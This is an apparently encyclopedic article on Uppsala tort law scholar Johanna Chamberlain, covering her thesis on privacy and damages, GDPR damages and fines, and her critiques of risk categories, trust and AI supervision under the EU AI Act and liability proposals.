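# Johanna Chamberlain: Tort Law Scholar at Uppsala University

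## Legal training and the thesis on privacy and damages, to 2020

Johanna Chamberlain is a Swedish legal scholar who works on tort law, the rules on when people must compensate others for harm they cause outside a contract. She is a docent and senior lecturer in private law at Uppsala University's Department of Law, according to the university's *PFAS contamination does not have to be time-barred* (2026).

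Docent is an academic title, often translated as associate professor, and not a job. It corresponds to about four years of full-time research after the doctorate, according to Uppsala University's *New associate professors at the Department of Law* (2025), and the holder must have considerably broadened and deepened the work of the thesis. Most holders, including Chamberlain, are employed as senior lecturers.

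### Tort law and immaterial harm in Sweden

A person who sues in tort has to show that harm occurred and that the defendant is answerable for its cause. Usually the claimant also has to show fault, meaning that the person who caused the harm acted negligently or intentionally. Under this fault-based liability, a cyclist who hits a pedestrian while reading his phone has to pay damages because he was careless. Under strict liability, someone has to pay for harm from a given activity or thing even if nobody was at fault. Swedish dog owners are strictly liable, so an owner who held the dog on a short lead and took every reasonable precaution still has to pay if it bites someone.

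Compensation also depends on the kind of harm. Economic loss, such as medical bills, lost wages or repair costs, is generally recoverable once the claimant has proved an injury or damage to property. Compensation for a purely financial loss, without injury or property damage, normally requires a crime. Immaterial harm, which EU legislation calls non-material damage, has no direct economic measure and includes distress and loss of privacy. Swedish courts award money for it only where there is a specific legal basis.

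One such basis is Chapter 2, section 3 of the Tort Liability Act, the subject of the doctoral thesis *Kränkningsersättning*. Someone who seriously violates another person through a crime against that person's body, liberty, peace or honour must pay for the violation itself, even if no court has convicted the offender. Another basis is the Discrimination Act, which requires anyone who breaks its prohibitions to compensate the victim. *Diskrimineringsansvar*, a doctoral thesis on liability under that act, notes that the payment is also meant to prevent further discrimination. Since 1 April 2018, the Tort Liability Act has also given people a right to damages from the state or a municipality for violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. The Supreme Court and the Chancellor of Justice, the official who handles damages claims against the state, had already accepted such claims without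 direct support in Swedish statute.

The rule is an obstacle in privacy cases because the victim has often lost no money. Suppose someone reads a colleague's old love letters aloud at a party. The colleague feels exposed and may lose friends, but she has no financial loss to claim. She gets compensation only if the act is a serious violation through one of the listed crimes, or if another legal basis applies.

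### *Integritet och skadestånd*

In 2020 Chamberlain defended her doctoral thesis, *Integritet och skadestånd* ("Privacy and tort law"), at the department where she now works. The thesis later helped her win an award, covered in Uppsala University's *Johanna Chamberlain receives 2024 Stig Strömholm Prize*. The thesis's entry in the Swedish catalogue Avhandlingar.se also lists Håkan Andersson, Jane Reichel and Eva Lindell-Frantz, without giving their roles. The earliest item in Lawpub's *Articles by Johanna Chamberlain* is a twelve-page survey from May 2019 on the status of European privacy protection in Swedish law.

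The thesis is about how tort law can help protect privacy, especially personal information, in the digital age. Chamberlain starts from the fact that Sweden has no general clause protecting privacy, apart from the European rules that bind it. She gives two reasons for this. Scholars and legislators have had such trouble defining privacy that many regard it as too vague an interest to regulate. Swedish legislators have also traditionally given priority to freedom of expression, freedom of the press and public access to official documents, which are often seen as the opposites of privacy.

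Sweden's constitution supports those priorities. Two fundamental laws, the Freedom of the Press Act and the Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression, give extra protection to speech in newspapers, television and other listed media. According to Isaksson's *Defamation and Privacy Law in Sweden*, a person can bring a legal action over such speech only in the cases and the manner that the two laws specify. A broad new right to damages for invasions of privacy would therefore not cover much of the press unless parliament also changed the constitution.

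The Swedish parliament did act early on one specific privacy problem, though it did not address privacy in general. A large census in the autumn of 1970 set off an intense public argument about databanks and personal records. The dissertation *Personlig integritet som informationspolitik* traces that argument to its result, the Data Act of 1973, one of the first national data protection laws in the world.

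Chamberlain describes this as a "negative" approach. Legislators cautiously, even reluctantly, attach sanctions to particular invasions of privacy, so protection is scattered across many areas of law. Even the constitutional guarantee is narrow and does not cover invasions by newspapers, private employers or ex-partners. It applies only to people's relations with government institutions, as Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2022* (2022) sets out, and only to significant invasions that involve surveillance or systematic monitoring without consent.

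She contrasts this with the "positive" rights from European law. Article 8 of the European Convention gives everyone a right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protect private life and personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, adds detailed duties for organisations that handle such data.

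Under the negative approach, a claimant must find a prohibition that covers what happened to her, or the case ends. Under the positive approach, she starts from the interest itself, and the court then considers whether the other side had good enough reason to interfere with it. A Swedish judge may have to apply both to the same facts. Chamberlain argues that lawyers need to understand both traditions to reconcile Swedish principles with the country's European obligations. She also briefly discusses the United States, where courts have recognised a right to privacy in tort since the early twentieth century.

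Swedish lawmakers got stuck trying to define privacy. Chamberlain instead borrows contextual integrity, a theory by the American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which holds that an information flow respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) rejects the familiar ideas that privacy is a right to control personal information or a right to restrict other people's access to it. In her account, people care most about whether information "flows appropriately".

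Lecture slides from KTH, the technical university in Stockholm, list four things to consider when judging a flow: the context, the roles of sender and recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the information passes. Applying them doesn't require deciding whether the information is "private" in the abstract. When a patient tells her doctor about a depression, for example, the context is health care, he hears it as her doctor, it concerns her health, and it passes in confidence. If he refers her to a specialist and sends the notes along, the flow still fits the setting. If he mentions the depression to her employer, the recipient's role is wrong and the confidence is broken, although the information is the same. If she had talked about it openly over lunch at work, one colleague could perhaps repeat it to another without breaking any norm.

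Chamberlain adapts this framework to digital conditions and uses it to reread Swedish damages cases on privacy invasions. She relates the principles of tort law to the established and emerging social norms of the situations in which the claims arose. She suggests that lawyers who understand how legal and social norms interact can get more privacy protection out of tort law. She still held this view in 2024, when she told Uppsala University that law "always evolves in a social and cultural context" and gave the legal protection of privacy as an especially obvious example.

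The approach is most useful where a statute leaves something to the judge's assessment. Under Chapter 2, section 3, for example, a court must decide whether a violation was serious, and a flow of information that plainly breaks the norms of its setting is a reason to think so. It is harder to see how contextual integrity could supply a legal basis where there is none. If no statute or European right covers the act, the claimant can show a flagrant breach of social norms and still receive no compensation.

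Relying on evolving norms also raises a problem of evidence. A hospital's norms are old and widely shared, but those for a new app may not exist yet, or may be whatever the company has accustomed its users to. A judge therefore needs some way to tell a norm from a habit. Published reviews of the thesis are hard to find, so it is unclear how other tort scholars see these points.

### Damages and fines under the GDPR

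Article 82 of the GDPR provides a much broader legal basis for compensating immaterial harm than the Swedish rules do. It gives a right to compensation to anyone who has suffered "material or non-material damage" from an infringement of the regulation (quoted in Duke University's *Matrix GDPR*, 2021). The claimant does not have to show that a crime was committed, and the defendant can be a company or a public authority. Article 82 fills much of the gap Chamberlain describes when a privacy complaint concerns the handling of personal data.

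The same infringement can also lead to a fine. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, Article 83 lets data protection authorities impose fines at two levels. The maximum is €10 million or 2% of global turnover, whichever is higher, for failures in matters such as record-keeping and data security. For breaches of the basic data protection principles or of individuals' rights, it is €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. Duke University points out that the turnover may be that of a whole corporate group, even if only one business unit broke the rules.

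Chamberlain and Reichel (2020) published *The Relationship Between Damages and Administrative Fines in the EU General Data Protection Regulation* in the *Mississippi Law Journal*. Reichel is a scholar of administrative law, the field to which the fines belong. The media law blog Inforrm refers readers to the article for the link between public enforcement by authorities and private enforcement by people who have suffered damage.

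In principle, an authority imposes fines to punish and deter, while a court awards damages to compensate for a loss. In practice, the two could easily overlap. A judge might think a company should pay its victims more if it broke the rules on purpose, or less if it has already paid a heavy fine. When the article came out, the EU Court of Justice had not yet ruled on Article 82.

The Court has since ruled many times. Sandberg (2026), a data protection officer at an insurance company who wrote his doctoral thesis on the article, reviews the past three years' judgments in *Skadeståndsansvaret enligt GDPR*. The leading case, C-300/21, began when the Austrian postal service used an algorithm to guess people's party sympathies. A man who was offended by the guess about him sought €1,000. The Court held that an infringement alone does not entitle a claimant to compensation. The claimant must also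 prove damage that is distinct from the infringement and caused by it. Later judgments add that an infringement does not create a presumption of damage.

In the same case the Court rejected any threshold of seriousness, so even slight immaterial harm gives a right to compensation. This is more generous than the Swedish rule on violations through crime. The claimant still has to prove some harm. In Case C-340/21, which followed a hacker attack on the Bulgarian tax authority, the Court held that the risk of someone misusing the leaked data later is not itself damage, but that a person's well-founded fear of such misuse can be. Most of what the Court has accepted as immaterial harm so far consists of emotional reactions of this kind.

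Lawyers used to disagree about whether Article 82 imposed strict liability or liability for negligence. The Court settled on negligence, but once the claimant has shown an infringement, the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) must prove that it was not negligent. It can do so by showing that it took appropriate technical and organisational measures, and it also escapes liability if it shows that the lack of such measures did not contribute to the harm. It cannot escape liability by blaming employees who neglected internal instructions. Sandberg notes that the Court has not yet said what happens when an employee deliberately defies instructions, or how far the presumption of negligence extends to firms that process data on a controller's behalf.

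Chamberlain and Reichel examined the relationship between damages and fines, and the Court has kept the two remedies separate. Damages under Article 82 are meant to compensate in full, not to deter or punish. The gravity of the infringement, the degree of fault and the criteria for fines under Article 83 therefore do not affect the amount, so a deliberate breach and a careless one that cause the same distress lead to the same award. Swedish compensation for discrimination, by contrast, has a preventive purpose. A court may count an apology towards full compensation, but it may not reduce the award because the controller has been ordered to stop.

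National law still determines the amount of compensation. Its rules must treat claimants under the GDPR no worse than people with comparable domestic claims, and must not make the right to compensation ineffective in practice. Within those limits, Swedish judges decide how much to award for distress over a data leak, in a legal system that has long been reluctant to compensate distress. They can award a small sum as long as it matches the harm, so a valid but minor claim may be worth less than the cost of suing.

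## The move to artificial intelligence and the article on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023

After her thesis, Chamberlain moved from the law faculty to Uppsala University's Department of Business Studies. ScholarLink's *Dr. Johanna Chamberlain*, a profile in an online academic directory, lists her as a postdoc in the department's commercial law unit from September 2021 to September 2023. She worked there on "AI and the Financial Markets", a project within WASP-HS, a Swedish research programme on AI in the humanities and social sciences funded by the Wallenberg foundations. Uppsala University's *Lectures with new associate professors at the Faculty of Law* (2024) describes her focus as the emerging EU rules on risk management and liability for AI systems.

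The project leader was Magnus Strand, a specialist in EU commercial law. His publications include two chapters from 2022 on closely related subjects, one on the Tort Liability Act and AI and one on liability in algorithmic trading (Uppsala University, *Magnus Strand*).

The researchers studied how AI in finance could harm individuals and whether it could increase systemic risk, the danger that trouble in one place spreads through the whole market. Uppsala University's *AI and the Financial Markets* lists two further aims: to map the existing "accountability infrastructure", including its gaps and inconsistencies, and to study empirically how firms try to manage the risks of the AI they use.

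Strand gives examples in Uppsala University's *The man who has confidence in AI*. Algorithms carry out about 80% of stock transactions, and some have misread the market and made share prices collapse. Banks also use algorithms to assess loan applicants. A system might mark an applicant down because she was ill for a long time, and Strand points out that discrimination law does not cover illness. If she sues, she will find it hard to prove why the system rejected her. Courts have ordered companies to hand over their program code as evidence, but most people cannot interpret it.

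Chamberlain told Uppsala University in 2024 that her interest in how law changes often leads her into areas that legislators are about to regulate. Risk, the subject of her article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, also appealed to her because scholars in many fields study it. The article appeared online in late 2022 and in print in March 2023.

### Risk in tort law

When Chamberlain wrote the article, the AI Act was still a proposal, which the European Commission had presented in April 2021. The proposal applied stricter rules to AI systems it classified as riskier. Chamberlain objects that risk is not a legal concept, a point she later developed with Kotsios in *Defining Risk and Promoting Trust in AI Systems*. She therefore looks for an area of law that already has methods for dealing with risk.

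Tort law has more general methods than insurance, the obvious candidate, because insurers define risk separately in each contract. A policy may cover burglary, for example, but not when the thief could walk in without forcing entry. Chamberlain discusses three of the methods from tort law.

Her main example is the assessment of negligence. A court begins with four questions:

1. How great was the risk of damage?
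2. How extensive could the damage have been?
3. What else could the person have done?
4. Could the person have realised all this?

The court then weighs the risk and the potential damage against the alternatives and the person's ability to foresee what might happen. In one of Chamberlain's everyday examples, someone saws a branch off a garden tree, and it might fall on another person's bike. The person sawing was probably negligent if the bike stood in plain view under the branch and would have taken ten seconds to move, but probably not if it lay hidden in long grass.

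Chamberlain also discusses strict liability, which traditionally covers activities such as industry, transport and military shooting exercises. It spreads the cost of accidents, places responsibility on those with the most knowledge and control, and avoids some difficult questions of causation. But many dangerous activities are useful, and if legislators impose strict liability too freely, companies may stop providing services that society needs. Legislators therefore have to weigh an activity's risks against its benefits before deciding which rule applies.

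People can also accept a risk themselves. A footballer who joins a game accepts some risk of injury, which makes him less likely to win damages if another player hurts him. In Swedish law a person can consent to minor assault, but not to assault of the standard degree. Here too, a court has to consider what the injured person agreed to and whether the other person went beyond it.

### The AI Act's four risk levels

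The proposed AI Act sorts AI systems in advance into four levels of risk. It prohibits systems at the highest level, unacceptable risk. These include systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques in harmful ways, and social scoring by public authorities. The proposal also bars the police from using AI to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, with limited exceptions.

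High-risk systems may enter the market if they meet set requirements. They include AI used as a safety component in products such as machines, medical devices and toys, where EU law already requires an outside assessment. They also include systems on a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, border control and law enforcement. The provider must have the system assessed before selling it and follow up on it afterwards.

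The main duty for limited-risk systems is to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, when it is reading their emotions, and when a realistic image or video is artificial. The proposal sets no mandatory requirements for minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters and computer games, but encourages voluntary codes of conduct. Chamberlain also classes chatbots as minimal-risk, which is inconsistent with her own account of the duty to inform people who interact with AI.

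She compares these levels with the methods of tort law. The high-risk level resembles strict liability, because in both cases legislators accept a dangerous activity for its benefits but attach conditions. The limited-risk level reminds her of assumption of risk, since people who know they are dealing with AI can decide whether to continue. She leaves open whether this knowledge should reduce their right to damages. It would be a large step from telling people that they are talking to a machine to concluding that they have accepted whatever harm it causes.

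Chamberlain also observes that the proposal treats the prohibited systems as riskier than electricity, railways and dynamite blasting, which are commonly subject to strict liability but remain legal. She sees this as a sign that the law now protects abstract values such as dignity and privacy as well as physical safety. The comparison is somewhat loose, because a legislator may ban social scoring for violating fundamental rights even if it is less likely than dynamite to injure anyone.

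Her central question is whether legislators can determine risk in advance at all. In a negligence case, the risk depends on all the circumstances, and people perceive the same risk differently. A fixed category cannot account for all of this.

She answers that standardisation is necessary anyway. Nobody can describe every risk an AI system might pose, since many are still unknown. The alternative would be a general rule that anyone who uses AI without sufficient care must pay for the harm. Companies would then interpret "sufficient care" in their own ways and could try out dangerous uses, which courts would assess only after the damage had occurred. Chamberlain thinks such a rule works for ordinary accidents, such as a smashed vase, but that AI needs rules in advance.

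In her article, Chamberlain accepts the Act's risk categories but wants legislators to monitor and adjust them continually. For example, someone might use data from a spam filter or a video game to profile people, although the proposal treats such systems as minimal risk. She also notes that a list of prohibited uses may miss harmful new practices. The GDPR instead lists the conditions under which organisations may process personal data.

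The contrast between the Act and tort law is also less sharp than her central question suggests. Courts judge negligence case by case, but strict liability rests on a judgement made in advance about a whole class of activities. Swedish law, for example, applies the same rule to gentle and aggressive dogs. The main difference is that the AI Act regulates which systems companies may sell and on what conditions, whereas tort law determines who pays after someone has suffered harm.

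### The European Parliament's plan for liability

The AI Act proposal contains no rules on liability, so Chamberlain turns to an earlier plan, the European Parliament's resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*. Parliament adopted it on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. In it, Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI and attached a draft text.

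The plan covers operators, who either control the risk of running an AI system and benefit from running it, or continuously supply its data and essential technical support. Parliament compares an operator with the owner of a car. The operator of a high-risk system would be strictly liable for harm the system caused, even if the operator had taken care or the system had acted autonomously. The only general defence would be force majeure, an extraordinary event beyond the operator's control. Compensation would be capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or immaterial harm.

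Chamberlain calls the strict liability proposal "quite radical" because it treats all high-risk AI systems in advance as similar to the dangerous activities that traditionally justify strict liability. She also expects controversy, since attitudes to strict liability differ greatly between EU countries. But she finds Parliament's definition of high risk helpful. It is based on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is and how people use the system. These factors resemble those in a negligence assessment.

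Chamberlain sometimes reads Parliament's plan too closely together with the AI Act. Parliament wanted an exhaustive list of high-risk systems, reviewed at least every six months. She places this list in an annex to the AI Act, but it belongs to the separate liability regulation that Parliament requested in a resolution six months before the AI Act was proposed. A system could therefore have been high-risk under one law and not under the other.

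This affects her account of AI systems that are not high-risk. Chamberlain writes that limited-risk systems would carry a presumption of fault, while minimal-risk systems would remain under the ordinary negligence rule. Parliament's plan was stricter. Paragraph 20 of the resolution and Article 8 of the draft regulation both presume that the operator was at fault for every AI system not on the high-risk list. If a spam filter caused harm that the regulation covered, its operator would have to disprove negligence, for instance by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the available updates.

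Chamberlain compares the presumption of fault with Article 82 of the GDPR, which she describes as a form of strict liability. The EU Court of Justice later interpreted that article as liability for presumed negligence, so the two rules are closer than she assumed.

Parliament also wanted compulsory insurance for high-risk systems. Chamberlain asks how anyone can insure against largely unknown risks, but does not think this is a serious obstacle, because insurers have always worked with imagined scenarios. Parliament was more worried, warning that insurers lacked data on past claims and that premiums could become high enough to hold back research. It still rejected using a publicly funded EU compensation scheme to fill gaps in insurance.

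She also reads one paragraph as support for a slow and careful risk assessment, because Parliament wanted the assessment to begin at the same time as the product safety assessment. But Parliament asked for a fast-track procedure. It wanted the two assessments to start together so that no high-risk system would reach the market unclassified by the Commission and therefore without compulsory insurance.

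Immaterial harm is the issue most relevant to Chamberlain's earlier work. She writes that it could become the most common kind of harm from AI, as with data protection breaches, and that a right to compensation similar to the one in Article 82 of the GDPR may well be justified. Swedish law would otherwise require a specific legal basis for compensation. Parliament's plan offers much less, covering immaterial harm only if it is significant and leads to a verifiable economic loss. Someone who suffered only distress after an AI system violated her privacy could not claim, though she perhaps could if she also lost income.

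### Objections to using risk categories in liability law

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed two directives instead of following Parliament's plan. Chamberlain discusses them only briefly. The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue for negligence under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had influenced what the system did. The other proposal revised the Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products.

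Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) write in *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?* that the Commission avoided strict liability and a full reversal of the burden of proof because businesses had objected. The Commission planned to reconsider strict liability after five years.

Chamberlain says that these proposals did not focus on risk categories. But the AI Liability Directive took its definition of high-risk systems from the AI Act, and some of its help for claimants depended on that definition. Hacker (2023), in *The European AI Liability Directives*, argues that this confuses the risk to society with the risk to an individual. If an AI system would seriously harm only five people in a society of one million, legislators might reasonably decide that the total risk is too small for the high-risk category. Those five people would then lose the procedural help that the directive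 gave to victims of high-risk systems, even though they need compensation as much as anyone else.

This objection is a stronger reason to doubt fixed categories than the variety of circumstances Chamberlain describes. If the AI Act puts a system in too low a category, the authorities supervise it less than they should. If liability law uses the same category, someone who has already been harmed may also lose her case. Chamberlain accepts standardisation for regulating AI, but her reasons for it do not show that liability law should use the same categories.

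Hacker favours strict liability for some high-risk AI systems that society does not want to cause any harm, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. He would not apply it to credit scoring, because a system that ranks applicants will always disadvantage some of them, even when it works properly. For credit scoring, he would have the law only presume a defect and causation, and let the defendant disprove them. This is a problem for Chamberlain's parallel between high-risk AI and strict liability. Credit scoring, one of the subjects of Strand's project, is high-risk under the AI Act, but a bank should not have to compensate everyone to whom it correctly refuses a loan.

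Noto La Diega and Bezerra make the more basic objection that the concept of risk is misplaced in the AI Liability Directive, because tort law acts after harm has occurred. Yet they also argue that the inherent risks of AI could justify strict liability. The two positions are compatible if risk helps legislators choose the liability rule but does not determine whether a particular victim gets compensation. Chamberlain describes strict liability for traditional dangerous activities in the same way.

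They suggest Article 2050 of the Italian Civil Code as a possible model. Under this rule, anyone who harms others through an activity that is dangerous by nature, or because of the means used, must pay unless he proves he took suitable measures to prevent the harm. Liability depends on the danger of the activity, so the rule doesn't require a closed list of technologies. But it gives companies less certainty, because they may not know whether an activity counts as dangerous until a court decides.

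Even a generous liability rule helps only if the law recognises the harm. Li points out in *Risk regulation and tort damage in the era of AI* that the AI Act covers many risks to fundamental rights for which tort law may offer no compensation. If a recruitment system rejects people because it learned from discriminatory data, they cannot claim under the revised Product Liability Directive for the lost opportunity or their distress. If a social media platform uses AI to manipulate its users, the law is unlikely to treat their loss of autonomy as damage.

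Li's argument supports Chamberlain's concern about immaterial harm and shows why it is hard to resolve. EU countries have very different rules on which kinds of harm deserve compensation, and Li thinks harmonising them now would be unwise. He suggests separate compensation schemes if adapting tort law proves too difficult.

### What became of the proposals

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. The Act kept the proposal's risk levels and added a definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. These are the first two questions in Chamberlain's account of negligence. The definition leaves out what else the person could have done and what they could have foreseen.

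The final Act also makes the high-risk category somewhat less rigid. As Noto La Diega and Bezerra explain, it exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk, such as certain tools that detect patterns in decision-making, unless they profile people. Providers can also argue that their system is not high-risk. This allows some of the individual assessment that Chamberlain found lacking in the proposal, but it makes the rules less predictable.

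Most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the EU governments agreed on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and formally did so that October. The EU also did not adopt the strict liability for operators that Parliament had requested. A person who wants to sue an AI operator for negligence therefore still relies mainly on national tort law, or on the GDPR if the case concerns personal data.

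The revised Product Liability Directive became law in 2024. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. Victims do not have to prove the manufacturer's negligence, but they must show a defect, damage and a causal link. Presumptions can make this easier in difficult cases. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm but leaves compensation for other immaterial harm to national law.

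In its report *En ny produktansvarslag* (SOU 2025:103), a Swedish government inquiry proposed a new Product Liability Act to implement the directive. Lovisa Halje and Eva Lindell-Frantz wrote a consultation response to the report, according to Halje's Lund University page. Lindell-Frantz's name also appears in the catalogue entry for Chamberlain's thesis.

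## Writings on risk, trust, supervision and data, 2022 to 2025

Between 2022 and 2025, Chamberlain's work widened from who pays for harm to how the EU words its technology laws and who enforces them. She had begun to move in this direction in December 2021 with an article on GDPR fines in Swedish practice, which Lawpub lists as *Effektiva, proportionerliga, avskräckande?* ("Effective, proportionate, dissuasive?"). The title repeats the three qualities that the GDPR requires of every fine.

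Chamberlain's main work on the terms "risk" and "trust" is a chapter written with Andreas Kotsios, a senior lecturer, in Bergström and Mitsilegas's open-access collection *EU Law in the Digital Age* (2025). They begin by observing that risk and trust now dominate both the debate on AI and the legislation, although neither is necessarily a legal concept in the narrow sense. Much of their criticism of the EU's approach is based on the difference between risk and uncertainty.

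### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight set out the distinction between risk and uncertainty in 1921. People don't know what will happen in either case, but under risk they can estimate how likely each outcome is.

An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down by looking up how many of 100,000 similar houses burned down last year. It has no such record for a new chatbot that teenagers start asking for medical advice. The chatbot may change every few months, and it may do harm in ways nobody has thought of.

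This matters because the AI Act's definition of risk depends partly on the probability of harm. Suppose a failure would cause €1 million in damage. If the chance of failure is one in 1,000, the expected loss is €1,000, and a company can compare that with the cost of preventing it. If the chance is known only to lie between one in 100,000 and one in 100, the expected loss could be anything from €10 to €10,000, and the company can't use the definition to work out whether a €2,000 safeguard is worth buying.

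The line between risk and uncertainty is not sharp in practice. Experts often estimate probabilities from little evidence, and uncertainty can turn into risk as experience accumulates. People could once only guess how often self-driving cars would crash, but every kilometre the cars drive adds to the accident statistics. This supports Chamberlain's earlier view that legislators should keep adjusting the AI Act's risk categories. It fits less well with her confidence in insurers, who can imagine a scenario without knowing what premium to charge for it.

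Chamberlain and Kotsios also compare the AI Act with data protection law. Both are risk-based, but Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, points to a basic difference. Under the GDPR, the level of risk affects what an organisation has to do, but not whether the regulation applies. Under the AI Act, the risk category determines which systems come under scrutiny. If legislators underestimate the risk of a type of AI system, its providers may have almost no duties under the Act, whereas a company that underestimates the risk of its data processing still has to respect the GDPR's basic principles.

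### From controlled risk to trust

As Chamberlain and Kotsios summarise it, the EU argues that the law has to control the risks of AI systems so that individuals will trust the technology and AI services can move freely within the internal market. According to *Beyond Digital Pessimism*, a chapter on trust in EU digital law, the Commission also expects people to use digital services more readily if laws prevent harm, and expects this use to bring innovation and growth.

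Chamberlain and Kotsios find both words "rather problematic" as emerging legal notions. The terms are broad and need clearer limits, and the authors think that using them to formulate the law's goals and techniques creates further uncertainties.

Trust is the harder of the two to turn into law. An authority can check whether a provider tested its system and kept the required records, but it can't order the public to trust the result. Trust also doesn't reliably match a system's quality. A loan applicant may distrust a scoring system that treats her fairly, and a teenager may trust a chatbot that gives him dangerous advice. If trust were the only aim, that chatbot would meet it. Legislators presumably want people to trust systems that deserve it, so the law must first define what makes a system trustworthy.

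*Beyond Digital Pessimism* also questions whether less harm leads to more trust. It defines trust as the willingness to accept vulnerability to what others do. EU digital law concentrates on preventing data breaches, unlawful profiling, manipulation and the like, so the Commission seems to assume that trust already exists and only needs protection. But a patient may not want to tell a clinic's app about her depression even if she has never heard of a breach there.

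Air travel suggests the Commission's reasoning can hold. Passengers board planes they don't understand, partly because the authorities control the risks so strictly. But aviation regulators have decades of accident reports. For a new AI product, an authority can at most confirm that the provider dealt with the harms somebody had thought of. If people take this as a general assurance of safety, they will trust the product more than the evidence justifies. The distinction between risk and uncertainty therefore matters as much for trust as for the risk categories.

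Chamberlain had already written about both concepts in *A short genealogy of risk and trust in EU law*, an eighteen-page article that Lawpub lists under her name. It appeared in November 2022 in *Europarättslig tidskrift*, a Swedish journal of European law. It covers the history of the two concepts in EU law, whereas the chapter with Kotsios concentrates on AI.

The meaning of risk has changed over that history. In *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation*, Vargas and De Gregorio argue that EU digital policy is moving away from the roots of risk regulation, especially the precautionary principle. This principle dealt openly with uncertainty by letting authorities restrict a product before scientists had settled whether it was harmful. In their account, digital rules depend less on scientific evidence and increasingly on constitutional values. This fits Chamberlain's earlier observation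 about the values behind the AI Act's prohibitions. The probability and size of an injury to dignity are difficult to estimate.

### Carey on systemic risk

Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, makes a closely related criticism of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products. Legislators added these rules to the Commission's original proposal after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The rules divide models into those that pose "systemic risk" and those that don't, instead of using the Act's levels for AI systems. Providers of models that pose systemic risk have extra duties.

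A model meets the test if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that it does if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative and can change the threshold. A provider can argue that its model's specific characteristics should exempt it.

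The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, and Chamberlain's postdoctoral project used it in that sense. Carey considers the systemic risks of AI far more speculative and diffuse than those behind the 2008 financial crisis, because many of them depend on how a model interacts with society. He concludes that the Act uses the term as a proxy for not knowing what the models will do.

In his view, this makes the law uncertain and leaves companies to decide much of what systemic risk means. He also sees a gap in the Act, which addresses systemic risk in models even though people come into contact with the systems that companies build on them. If millions of lonely people came to rely on a companion app, the provider of the underlying model might have to assess systemic risks, but the app itself would escape close oversight unless it fit one of the Act's high-risk categories.

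Carey agrees with Chamberlain and Kotsios that the EU writes about risk where it often faces uncertainty, and that this causes legal problems. Neither he nor Chamberlain wants to leave general-purpose AI unregulated. The chapter covers AI regulation more broadly than Carey does and discusses trust separately. Carey concentrates on one category and brings up trust mainly when he warns that the Act treats models as safe because they comply with its rules.

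Chamberlain and Carey differ more on flexibility. Chamberlain recommends categories that can be adjusted. Carey examines one and finds that it gives providers little clear guidance in advance. A company may plan a model around the current threshold, and the Commission may then change that threshold before the model is released.

He shows that adjusting the threshold has drawbacks, but not that a rigid rule would be better. A fixed threshold would be predictable, but it would stay in place even after it stopped covering the models that matter. A proxy is also hard to avoid when legislators can't measure the danger itself, and a developer can calculate the amount of computation before anyone uses the model. The objection to companies defining systemic risk for themselves is harder to answer, since they benefit from a narrow definition.

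### Who supervises AI

Mhundwa (2025) complains in *Maria Bergström and Valsamis Mitsilegas*, a review of the collection, that it has little on how national institutions will apply the new EU laws. Chamberlain had written about this aspect of regulation with Jane Reichel, her co-author on GDPR damages and fines. Their article *Supervision of Artificial Intelligence in the EU and the Protection of Privacy* appeared in *FIU Law Review*'s *Volume 17, Number 2 (2023) Symposium* (2023), an issue of Florida International University's law journal that grew out of a 2022 privacy forum in Stockholm.

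The AI Act was still a proposal at the time. Under the final version, national market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, including the prohibitions and the high-risk requirements, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Each country must also have a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale.

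The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), which oversees the EU's own institutions, notes that the Act recognises the importance of the national data protection authorities but does not itself make them market surveillance authorities. Member states decide whether to give them that role, but for AI in areas such as policing and border control, they have to choose either their data protection authority or another body with the same guarantees of independence. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* analyses the arrangements in 14 member states as of July 2025 and examines whether they gave data protection authorities a role.

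Data protection authorities were regulating AI before the AI Act, because most AI systems that make decisions about people also process personal data. When an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, the GDPR governs how the employer uses their data, and the AI Act classes the tool as high-risk. Two authorities may therefore examine the same tool under different laws, and one could accept it as a product while the other objects to the data it uses.

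The GDPR has a procedure for disagreements between data protection authorities in different countries. Under the "one-stop shop", these authorities must cooperate in cross-border cases, and the European Data Protection Board can issue general guidance and opinions. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports researchers' concern that the AI Act's still largely decentralised enforcement could be uneven across the EU.

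Cooperation between enforcers of the two laws is even less settled. In *The role of data protection authorities in the enforcement regime*, Mazur (2026) warns of inconsistent decisions on general-purpose AI under the GDPR and the AI Act. Without more specific rules, she writes, cooperation between data protection authorities and the AI Office may depend heavily on the principle of sincere cooperation, a general duty in the EU treaties to assist one another in good faith. The EU Court of Justice would have to decide what that duty requires here.

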